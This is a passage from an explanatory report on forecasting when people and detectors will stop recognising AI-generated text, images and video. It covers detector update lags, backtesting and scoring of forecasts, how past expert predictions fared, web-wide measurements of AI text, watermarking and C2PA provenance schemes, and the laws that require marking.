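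If detector updates took two months, new models came out every 2.8 months and one in ten caused detection to collapse, a journal would miss about 5% of synthetic text on average over the long run. Almost no month would be close to that average, because the journal would miss very little for two years or more, then nearly half of all synthetic text for two months. A forecast should therefore give the frequency and length of the bad periods as well as the average.

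The damage also depends on how fast people switch to the new model. If its share of synthetic text rises steadily from zero to half over six months, a detector that can't recognize the new model's text misses only about 8% of all synthetic text in the first two months. With steady growth, doubling the delay quadruples the amount of the new model's text that gets past the old detector. Nakajima and Mizuno cite research showing that scientists use each year's models for a shorter time than the previous year's. If that continues, a fixed delay will cover a growing share of the time a model is in use.

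Companies don't seem to publish how long their updates take, so forecasts have to rely on scattered examples. Pangram had trouble with GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts in March 2026 and did much better after an update in May. Miyachi and Uys provide the most detailed dates. The competition that supplies BitMind's training data picks up new generators within hours, but the three versions of the image detector came out 65 and 94 days apart. The April version was still in use in July. If generators appear at random times and each new detector version covers everything released before it, the average delay before a new generator is covered would be about 40 days, even if examples were collected instantly.

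Computation is unlikely to make the delay much longer. Pellegrini and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to update an image detector on new images plus a shrinking sample of old ones. After 20 simulated years, each update would need about 12% of the computation needed to retrain on everything. Collecting examples, testing for false positives and releasing the new version probably take most of the time.

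Once updated, text detectors can be very good at recognising text from recent models in ordinary use. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from short prompts. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two, although GPT-5.5 had been out for only about two months.

But detectors that are updated for new models still have weaknesses. When Epoch AI gave the same models five passages by a particular author and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results. For scientific writing they missed between 24% and 29%. The test included Pangram 3.3.2, the version that missed about a third of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts. A forecast for maintained detectors should therefore include assumptions about how people will use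 the models, because better prompts can lower the detection rate even when no new model is released.

### Testing a forecast on the past

Chronological backtesting checks a forecasting method against events that have already happened. The forecaster picks a past date, uses only information from before it, predicts what comes next and compares the prediction with the result. The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats the process. An ordinary test that mixes old and new generators at random can let a detector train on content from generators released after those it is tested on, which overstates how well it would have handled new generators.

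Pellegrini and colleagues tested detectors on 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024, arranged chronologically in nine groups of four. With default settings, their best type of network had an average AUROC of 0.993 on generators from the groups it had trained on and 0.946 on the next group. The difference is an estimate of how much AUROC falls when a detector's training data is one group behind, which is almost a year on average.

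Fontana and colleagues averaged their score for future fakes, which was close to chance, over every dataset that had not yet come out in the simulation, including ones years away. Pellegrini and colleagues set an easier test, using only the next group. The two results therefore cover different lengths of time as well as different kinds of fake. Performance on the next group matters more to a developer who updates a detector every few months.

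The same approach can test the failure-rate model itself. Suppose a forecaster had followed Nakajima and Mizuno's 20 releases in order and estimated the probability of each collapse as:

(collapses so far + 1) / (releases so far + 2)

This formula starts at 50% when there is no evidence and adjusts to the record. It would have given GPT-5 a 10% chance of breaking detectors and Muse-Glimmer 9.5%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The failure-rate formula scores 0.118, slightly worse than the 0.100 for always forecasting 0%.

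Most of the penalty comes from the first few forecasts, when the formula had little data. The Brier score also penalizes false certainty fairly lightly. A logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0% before a collapse gets an infinite penalty. That is closer to how a journal that had relied on the forecast would judge it. Still, 20 releases are too few to show that the failure-rate model predicts well, and a better test would need more vendors.

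Conjointly's surveys allow a small backtest of forecasts about human detection. A straight line through the d′ values for June 2023 and October 2024 predicts −0.27 for September 2025, meaning people would be right only about 45% of the time. The actual value was 0.03, and a forecast of no change from 2024 would have been off by only 0.05. The line failed because d′ had already reached zero and there was no particular reason for it to keep falling.

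A backtest is reliable only to the extent that it keeps past and future data separate. Miyachi and Uys did this by testing BitMind's image detector on images made after it was finished. The images have public dates, so outsiders can check that they were made later. The detector caught 92.9%, 92.0% and 91.7% of the images in three successive weeks, but three weeks is too short to measure a decline.

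### What to track for the best possible detector

No trend line can show when the best possible detector will fail, because its performance isn't in the data. A real detector's results only give a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between synthetic and real content. If the best existing detector's true positive rate fell from 97.4% to 80% with next year's models, at a false positive rate of 1%, that minimum would fall from 0.964 to 0.79. The true distance could still be 0.99 if nobody had found the features that would reveal it.

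Measured performance also depends on how much effort developers put into training. When Pellegrini and colleagues increased the number of altered copies of each training image from one to 16, average AUROC on the next generators rose from 0.817 to 0.937, and the last doubling still added 0.012. Better training could therefore hide a real decline in TV, and too little effort could be mistaken for one.

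A more informative measure is how much evidence the best known detector needs to meet a fixed standard, such as catching 90% of synthetic texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Testers could record the shortest text, or the fewest training examples, that any detector needs to meet that standard. Suppose the required length were 50 words one year, 100 the next and 200 the year after. If it kept doubling every year, a 500-word essay would become too short about 16 months after the last measurement.

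That date would apply to known detectors. The best possible detector can't fail before they do, so the calculation would give the earliest date that detector could fail, but not the latest.

### A repeated test that would make forecasts scoreable

Most disagreements about these forecasts would be easier to settle if one organisation ran the same test every three months. Each round would need new synthetic items from every major generator, including any released in the previous few weeks, and new real items of the same kinds. The organisers would keep the items secret until the round was over so no developer could train on them.

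| Failure | What to measure | A question for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | d′ of 600 adults who each judge 20 of 400 images | Will the 90% confidence interval lie between −0.1 and 0.1 by a given date? |
| Static detector | Share of synthetic items caught by a detector that nobody has updated since the first round | Will the next major release push it below 50%? |
| Maintained detector | Days from a model's release until a current detector catches 90% of its output | Will this take more than 60 days? |
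| Best possible detector | Shortest text with which any detector catches 90% | Will it exceed 500 words by a given date? |

All the detector measurements would use thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of real items, and setting such a threshold takes thousands of real items. Epoch AI's 495 human passages were enough to show that Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag human writing, but even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%. The passages also came from only 99 authors, so they provide less evidence than 495 independent ones, and using one passage per author would be better.

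The synthetic items should include a random, unfiltered sample of each generator's output. A separate set should contain the best of several attempts, since that is what a fraudster would use. Text should come from both plain prompts and prompts to imitate an author's style, and images and sound should include both original files and compressed copies. Each combination needs enough items to give a useful estimate on its own. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, a sample so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

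Some details of Epoch AI's test are worth copying. Epoch AI recorded the exact version of each detector, published the counts behind every percentage and removed titles and headings that might have revealed a model by its formatting. A repeated panel would also need to reuse some old items in every round. If participants' d′ falls on new images but stays the same on old ones, the generators have improved. If it changes on the old ones too, the participants have changed, perhaps because they have learned the signs or a different group signed up.

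Forecasters would submit probabilities before each round, whether from a curve, a failure rate or expert judgement, and the organisers would publish the scores afterwards. Four rounds a year with ten generators each would produce 40 results a year for a static detector, twice the 20 releases used to calculate the current failure rate.

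## Expert predictions and how earlier ones turned out

A forecast needs a probability, a deadline and a clear outcome to be scored properly. Most of the best-known predictions about synthetic content give a deadline at most. They can still be checked against later evidence, but whether they came true often depends on whether they are applied to unaided people, detectors that are not updated, detectors that are kept up to date, or the best possible detector.

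### What OpenAI expected in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it predicted that people would find generated text harder to recognise, but drew no strong conclusion about how well automated detectors would work in the short run. In the long run, it expected models to reproduce the distribution of human text, which would make detectors that examine only the content insufficient.

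The prediction about people was likely to hold, because untrained readers were already close to chance. In an experiment that OpenAI cited, they were right 54% of the time unaided and 72% with a tool that highlighted statistical signs of generated text. By early 2023, readers of short online profiles were right 50% to 52% of the time. Another experiment had already given OpenAI a hint that some readers would do much better. Online workers in it performed at about chance, while students who had first worked through several examples as a group did far better.

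When it released the largest GPT-2 that November, OpenAI also predicted that detection would become harder as models grew. In its tests, a simple classifier that used the frequencies of words and word pairs was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 but only 74% on text from the largest, which was 12 times the size. If accuracy had kept falling by 14 points for every 12-fold increase, it would have reached chance at about 70 times the size of the largest GPT-2. OpenAI passed that size the next year with GPT-3. But a stronger detector was already about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2, so the simple classifier's decline was a poor guide to how well other detectors could do.

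OpenAI's prediction came true for detectors that were not updated, such as the open GPT-2 detector, which in Jabarian and Imas's audit flagged almost every human passage as AI-written. It has not come true for detectors that are kept up to date. Nakajima and Mizuno's retrained detectors still caught nearly all the abstracts rewritten by the latest models available in August 2026. OpenAI was extrapolating from models that only continued a text, before assistant training gave models a more recognisable style.

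The long-run prediction has no date, so no result can refute it. It also assumes that models will match human text, which is the point in dispute.

*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes OpenAI's next detector, which caught 26% of AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if 10% of essays were AI-written, only about 24% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI withdrew the detector after less than six months because of its low accuracy.

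Two years after the withdrawal, Pangram and GPTZero made very few errors in Jabarian and Imas's audit. The withdrawal was evidence about one product, even though its maker knew more about language models than almost anyone. Still, it would have been reasonable at the time to take it as a sign that text detection was finished.

### Hao Li and the perfect deepfake

In September 2019, Hao Li, a deepfake pioneer at the University of Southern California, guessed that perfect deepfakes were two to three years away, MIT Technology Review reported. He soon shortened his estimate to six to twelve months for "perfectly real" images and videos, according to TechSpot. In WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), he gave the same range and added that "the best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish" such fakes from real videos.

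The later deadline was therefore about October 2020. For unaided people, Li's prediction was early, but not unreasonably so. Early experiments disagreed on how well people could detect deepfakes. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, dates the change later. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026) writes that the latest video models no longer produce the flicker and warping around the eyes and jawline that were once reliable signs of a deepfake.

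Li's prediction about the best possible algorithm was wrong by at least five years for the webcam videos that Richings and colleagues tested in 2025. Their retrained detector still caught almost all the newer deepfakes in those videos, with very few false alarms. Detectors do much worse on clips that circulate online.

Li made this mistake partly because he was impressed by Zao, a Chinese app that could put a user's face into a film clip from one picture and topped China's iPhone download chart within days. The app was good evidence that convincing fakes would soon be cheap and easy to make, but it gave no evidence about whether forensic software, which looks for traces that the app's users can't see, could detect them.

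A weaker reading of the forecast is that someone would make at least one perfect fake by the deadline. That may have happened, but nobody could check, because a perfect fake would never be detected.

### How a guess became an official figure

Europol, the EU's police agency, said in *Facing reality?* (2022) that experts expected as much as 90% of online content to be synthetic by 2026. Its only source for this was a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a writer and consultant on deepfakes.

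Schick put the idea differently in different interviews. In February 2021, she said that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that all content was wholly or partly AI-generated (Schaefer, 2021, *The hope and peril of synthetic content*). Two months later, she said that some experts, whom she did not name, expected up to 90% of *audiovisual* content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and she called the figure "a really punchy stat" (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). By January 2023, she thought that 90% of all online content might be AI-generated by 2025, according to PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023).

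In less than two years, the deadline had moved forward by about five years and the claim had expanded from sound and pictures to everything online. The 90% figure had not changed, which suggests that no one was recalculating it.

Europol's name then gave the figure more authority than its original source could. In *Sourcing Truth*, Klein (2024) explains that he thought the figure hyperbolic but repeated it in his newsletter because a news site credited it to Europol, which seemed a respectable source. A reader who saw it in the newsletter, on the news site and in Europol's report might have counted three sources, although the figure originally came from one book.

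Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, made an even higher prediction. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (2025), he recalls predicting in about 2020 that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick didn't name her experts, so it is impossible to tell whether his number supports hers independently or comes from the same conversations.

### What the web looks like in 2026

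The best check on the 90% figure is the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Pew ran a detector on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship.

Detector errors can't explain the gap between 10% and 90%. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If 90% of the July pages had been AI-written, it would have had to miss about 89% of the AI-written ones. Pangram's commercial detector, which Pew ran on 62,370 of the pages, produced similar totals. But Pew's agreement statistics imply that when one detector flagged a page, the other also flagged it only about 60% of the time, so the overall share is more trustworthy than the result for any one page.

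Many of the pages are old, however, and could not have been written by AI. Counting only newer material gives much higher figures:

| What was counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| English webpages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| New English articles and listicles | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% |

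One weakness of the second row is that only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date, and those that do are not a random sample, according to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The third row comes from a study by Dolezal and colleagues that FlowingData (2026) summarises. The last row comes from the marketing agency Graphite, which counts an article only if most of its text appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Pew used a lower threshold that also included pages with substantial AI editing.

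In Pew's 2026 samples, AI text appeared on about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

None of these figures is close to 90%, so the forecast failed for written webpages. It hasn't yet been scored for video, because the version Schick gave in April 2021, which was about audiovisual content, runs until about 2030. Europol's figure covered images, sound, video and text in every language, while Pew examined only English text on pages that anyone can open without paying or logging in. Taken literally, Europol's "as much as 90%" is also consistent with any lower share, so a low figure can't disprove it.

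Both figures concern how much content is synthetic, not whether people or programs can recognise it. People or programs might easily sort a web that was 90% synthetic, yet be unable to find one convincing fake among a thousand items. Pew's method also relies on a detector, so if new models started to evade that detector, the measured share could fall while the real share rose.

### Recent forecasts

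In May 2025 Matthew Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, was more cautious. "I don't see a deluge of photorealistic images happening in 2025," he said in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), though he thought a deluge of "AI slop" was a different matter. His work with Kamali and colleagues supported this view, since people recognised 76% of the AI images that the team had selected for realism and were much more accurate on unselected images. Groh distinguished a generator's best output from its usual output, which Li's forecast and the 90% estimate did not do.

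His forecast is still hard to score because he didn't define a deluge. People correctly judged portraits generated that July 85% of the time, which supports him. But Epoch AI found that people recognised only 54% of images from models released since 2025, which counts against him. Neither result measures how many photorealistic images people posted.

Lyu cites an estimate from the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth of almost 900%. These figures are inconsistent. That rise is a fourfold increase per year, or 300% annual growth. At 900% a year, the total would have reached 50 million.

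Hany Farid, one of the best-known experts in digital forensics, estimated in October 2026 that half of the content widely viewed online was fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. He was describing the present, and his figure can't be compared directly with Pew's 10% because he was talking about what people see, while Pew's sample counts a page that nobody reads as much as a popular one.

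In January 2026, Lyu predicted that deepfakes would move from finished clips to live performance, with whole participants in video calls synthesised in real time and fraudsters using avatars that respond to the victim. He also thought that voice cloning had already crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Published listening tests don't show this, because people in Barrington and colleagues' experiment could still tell clones from real voices 64% of the time, though newer clones may well be better. His forecast about calls is plausible, but it doesn't state how many calls would be faked or how convincingly. A single successful fraud could therefore be counted as confirming it, and nobody has specified a stricter test.

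Riparbelli still expects AI's share of internet content to get close to 95% "in the coming years". He gives no date this time.

### Two questions that could be settled

A forecast about how common synthetic content will become could build on Pew's method:

*Will at least 20% of 10,000 random English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2028 snapshot show signs of AI authorship?*

Common Crawl is the public web archive that Pew used, so anyone could repeat the count. The test would use the newest commercial version of Pangram, set to flag no more than 1% of pages from 2021. The question would be void if that version detected less than 80% of web-style text from the leading models of the time, because a low count might then only reflect the detector's failure.

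A threshold of 20% would separate two reasonable forecasts of the share of all web pages that will contain AI text in July 2028. The share of .com pages with AI text roughly doubled in 18 months, from 4.7% in late 2024 to 9.4% in 2026. If the share of all pages kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 25%. If it rose by the same number of percentage points as before, it would reach about 16%.

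Lyu's forecast about video calls needs a test of people:

*In the largest experiment published by the end of 2027 on live, fully synthetic callers, will the 90% confidence interval for d′ lie entirely below 0.5?*

A d′ of 0.5 corresponds to 60% accuracy for someone with no bias toward either answer. A qualifying experiment would need at least 300 adults, each taking part in four video calls of three minutes or more. Half the callers would be real people and a publicly available tool would generate the other half, and participants would know this. With 1,200 judgements, the margin of error would be about 0.12 if people were close to chance, so the answer would be "yes" if the estimate were below about 0.38. If nobody published a qualifying experiment, the question would be void, because counting that outcome as "no" would reward forecasters for predicting that researchers would be slow.

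### When judgement beats a trend line

Extrapolation works while the causes of a trend stay the same. In Graphite's data, the share of articles generated by AI reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. A straight line through those points gives 60% after three years, but the share stayed at about half. To foresee this levelling off, a forecaster would have had to ask what publishers gain from each additional AI article and when that gain would end. Incentives also help explain why commercial assistants have kept a recognisable style, since most of their customers don't need undetectable text.

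Judgement also helps in predicting the effects of regulation, because the dates are often known in advance but the effects don't appear in past data. A trend line fitted to data from before August 2026 does not account for the EU's transparency obligations, which began to apply that month. A person can at least reason that large companies are likely to comply and fraudsters are not.

Abrupt changes in method matter most for detectors. Both known collapses came with a new generation or family of models, so someone who knows that another is coming has good reason to forecast a failure rate above the 10% average.

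But judgement can also make a forecast worse, as it did when Li cut his estimate from years to months. Forecasters can guard against this by recording the trend forecast and the adjusted forecast separately, then scoring both. Suppose a forecaster raises the 10% to 40% for every new generation. Under the Brier score, the penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.36 when a detector fails, and rises from 0.01 to 0.16 when it doesn't. The adjustment improves the average score if new generations break detectors more than a quarter of the time.

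## Marking content where it is made: watermarks and signed records

Detectors look for differences that a generator leaves by accident, and a new model may not leave the same ones. Developers can instead mark content on purpose, either with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content itself, or with a provenance record, which is signed information attached to a file. Neither relies on flaws in the content, so both could keep working after people and detectors can no longer tell synthetic content from real content. But they only help if generators, cameras and websites use them.

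### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme simple enough to follow by hand. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before the model picks one, the watermarking program takes three steps:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
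2. It uses the random numbers to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, for example half and half.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens, and the model then draws a token as usual.

In the researchers' main example, the third step multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before this step, the model now picks a green one 88% of the time. If a red token, such as "Obama" after "Barack", had a 99% chance before, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time.

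Checking a text doesn't require the model. Anyone with the key can recreate the green list at each position and count how many tokens are on it. The test statistic is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green and g is the number of green tokens in the text. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green and the checker counts 130 green tokens. Someone writing without the key would use 100 on average, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

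Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Their marked texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of these texts. If 1% of all texts were marked, about 99.7% of the flagged texts would be marked, compared with 50% for a detector that misjudges 1% of marked texts and 1% of unmarked ones. Most of the texts the test missed had left the model little choice of words, such as passages it had memorised.

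The false positive rate comes from the random lists, so it should be the same for native and non-native writers, and a new model release shouldn't change it. One exception is a human text that keeps repeating a phrase whose tokens happen to be green. Counting each phrase once fixes this.

### The text watermarks now in use

Favouring green tokens can make a model's writing worse. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies in which watermarks made models less useful or worse at following instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic use methods that do less harm to the writing.

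OpenAI calls its method textGrain. At each step, it prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities and uses the key to select one. The versions average out to the original probabilities. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". One version could make the odds 80 to 20 and another 20 to 80. A reader without the key sees both words equally often, but a checker with the key finds that the model chose the word that the selected version favoured 80% of the time.

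Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a key and a few preceding words determine which of the plausible next words the model picks. Google tested the method on some of its Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. OpenAI also found no loss of quality on its benchmarks.

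OpenAI's watermark is much harder to detect than the one in the 2023 experiment. OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after 25% of the words had changed (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). In a test of all 24 official EU languages, detection rates ranged from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish, before OpenAI strengthened the signal for the languages with lower rates. English is one of the 24 and so scored no higher than 69%, which means the 80% must come from an easier test or a stronger setting.

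If 1% of texts carried the watermark, fewer than half of the flags would be right at an 80% detection rate. OpenAI could raise the threshold, but would then miss more watermarked texts. For ordinary unedited text, a good commercial detector is currently more sensitive. Pangram missed none of the 297 passages by recent models in Epoch AI's test. The watermark's advantage is that its detector doesn't have to be trained on each new model's style.

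A watermark also can't show how much of the text a model wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude cleans it up or translates it. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for a checker to detect the mark, but that a translation carries it because Claude chooses every word. The mark therefore separates edited from generated text fairly well, except that a translated essay may contain only the writer's own ideas.

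Few people can check text for these watermarks. OpenAI limits access to its text detector to approved research and academic institutions. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Outsiders can't easily verify that a company marks its text either. Desyatirikov tried without the key, using a published test, and found no watermark in any of ten initial configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, a model whose text Anthropic says it marks. Experiments on an open model showed that a small change in how a developer sets up the watermark can hide it from this test while leaving it active.

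A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable's answers that was absent from two Claude models thought to be unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic started marking the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. A regulator checking compliance would still do better to ask for the key or a working detector.

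### Marks in images, video and sound

Google DeepMind's SynthID marks an image by changing its pixels very slightly, since an image has no word choices to steer. It hides a signal in a video's frames or a recording's sound wave in the same way (gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026)). An encoder program adds the signal, and a matching decoder looks for it.

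Compression often destroys the accidental traces that detectors rely on, but a watermark's designers can choose a signal that compression tends to preserve. SynthID's watermark is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). Its detector can also identify which regions of a partly edited image carry the watermark, according to *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026). That could help with photographs in which a generator has filled in one area, a kind of image BitMind's detector often missed.

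It is less clear how often the mark survives in practice. OpenAI, which uses SynthID for its images and audio, warns that heavy cropping and compression can make a watermark undetectable, and that even converting an image to JPEG may make its signals harder to detect, but it gives no survival rates. For audio, it recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds, longer than the roughly five-second clips that listeners heard in the voice-clone experiment. There seems to be no independent public measurement of how often SynthID survives the compression and resizing that large social networks apply.

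### Following a photograph from the camera to the screen

A provenance record can hold far more information than a watermark. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls them Content Credentials. Suppose a photographer covers a flood with a camera that supports the standard.

When the photographer takes the picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image data. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a private key stored in the camera. A certificate links that key to the manufacturer.

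The photographer then crops and brightens the picture. The editing program checks the camera's record and adds a second one containing a list of the edits, a new hash and the program's own signature. The first record stays in the file as part of its history.

A newspaper publishes the file with both records. A reader's browser or a checking website recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and displays the history. If someone changed the picture after the last signature, the hash won't match and the check will fail.

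A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed those statements and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the scene was genuine or that the newspaper's caption is right, because a camera signs a photo of a staged rescue just as it signs a photo of a real one. It also doesn't prove that a camera took the picture, since ChatGPT's images carry valid signatures too, with records that name OpenAI as the source. Readers therefore need to read the record, because a tick beside a picture could mislead them.

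A record can also settle questions that are hard to answer by inspection. If a phone's zoom invented the characters on a distant licence plate, the phone could record that it had used a generative step. An investigator would then know not to rely on the plate number.

A missing record doesn't prove that content is real or synthetic, because many cameras and programs never add one and files often lose theirs later. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways a file can lose its record. If photographs passed through three services in turn and each service kept 80% of the records, about 51% of the records would reach the reader. Because records can be lost, OpenAI puts both a record and a watermark in its images. The record gives more detail, but the watermark may remain after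 the record is lost.

### Who marks content, and who shows the marks

| Company | Text | Other content | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID in images, video and audio | Anyone, except for text |
| OpenAI | textGrain for ChatGPT in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | SynthID and C2PA in images, SynthID in audio, C2PA in PDFs | Anyone, except for text |
| Anthropic | SynthID-Text for 19 Claude models, worldwide | C2PA in supported files | Anyone, except for text |

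Six of the older Claude models may not mark their text reliably if a customer changes certain settings. But coverage has grown quickly. Anthropic began with only the models it launched from August 2026 onward and has since added models as old as Claude Opus 3.

Google opened its SynthID checking website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site covers content from four companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, and doesn't allow bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A reader can therefore check a suspicious picture, but a social network can't use the site to screen its feed. Apple's models will be added soon, according to Romero (2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

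Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID. The share of synthetic content that is marked is still unknown, because nobody knows the total. The count is also a poor guide to the images that matter most, since a person making a fake to deceive has good reason to use a generator that doesn't mark its output.

Platforms have been slower to show marks than generators have been to add them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. By August 2026, labels had become visible on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, according to an analysis that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Uuk also cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who says that AI providers will have to work with platforms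 to make the marks visible.

If platforms don't display watermarks and signed records, readers have to check for them. Gausen and colleagues point out that readers then need to know that a tool exists, have access to it and understand the result. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls a mark that only software can read "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Gausen and colleagues also conclude that provenance tools can't yet reliably verify a caller in real time.

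### Generators that don't take part

Voss notes that Google's detector leaves out most open-source tools. Openly released models are a harder problem than reluctant companies. The program that picks each token adds the text watermarks described above, and for a downloaded model this program runs on the user's computer. A developer can include a watermark in the released software but can't make anyone use it. Researchers have also tried to train the watermark into the model itself, which would at least cover people who use the model as released.

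Detectors most often missed text from Muse-Glimmer, a small model that anyone can download. Detectors and watermarks may therefore both be weakest on text from the same kind of model. Marks also have to withstand deliberate attacks, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can remove or forge some of them.

These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from a missing mark. Suppose 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are synthetic. If half of the synthetic ones carry a readable mark, a picture without a mark has about a 5% chance of being synthetic. But if all the synthetic pictures come from fraudsters who use generators that don't add marks, the chance is still 10% after the newsroom checks for one.

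### What the law requires

OpenAI had working prototypes of a text watermark for years before it used one. In April 2023, it surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Willison (2024) quotes. A legal requirement to mark output reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to comply too.

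| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Visible labels on synthetic content and hidden ones in file metadata; platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers put machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Those who publish deepfakes, or AI text on matters of public interest, label them | 2 August 2026 |
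| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers put hidden marks in images, video and audio and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| The same Act, as amended in 2025 | Large platforms keep and show provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| The same Act, as amended in 2025 | Makers of new cameras and phones let users add provenance data | 1 January 2028 |

The later EU date gave systems already on the market extra time (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge how many companies comply. Those that don't can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

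The EU's code of practice gives companies a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. About 190 organisations signed in July 2026.

Under the code, companies don't have to watermark computer code or text shorter than 200 tokens, which is about 150 words in English. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarks lower quality only in very short texts. Exempting short texts makes technical sense, because they also contain too little evidence to check reliably for a watermark. But the exemption covers many product reviews, dating profiles and social media posts, and readers already do little better than chance at telling which of these are synthetic.

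The three sets of rules complement one another. The EU's and China's rules require marks in text, which California's Act doesn't. California and China place duties on platforms, where many marks are now lost or hidden. From January 2027, California will also bar websites from knowingly hosting generators that don't add the required marks. That could reduce the gap left by open models, though it won't affect copies already downloaded.

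### Marking the synthetic or certifying the real

Marking synthetic content is appealing because a few large companies generate a great deal of it. One change at Google or OpenAI covers billions of items, and users don't have to do anything. This works well for people who don't mean to deceive, such as an advertiser posting a generated picture, but badly against fraud.

Certifying real content doesn't require fraudsters to cooperate. A photographer, newspaper or bank wants people to believe its material, so it has a reason to sign the file and keep the record intact. A signature is also just as hard to forge when generators produce perfect images, because its security depends on the key, not on how the picture looks.

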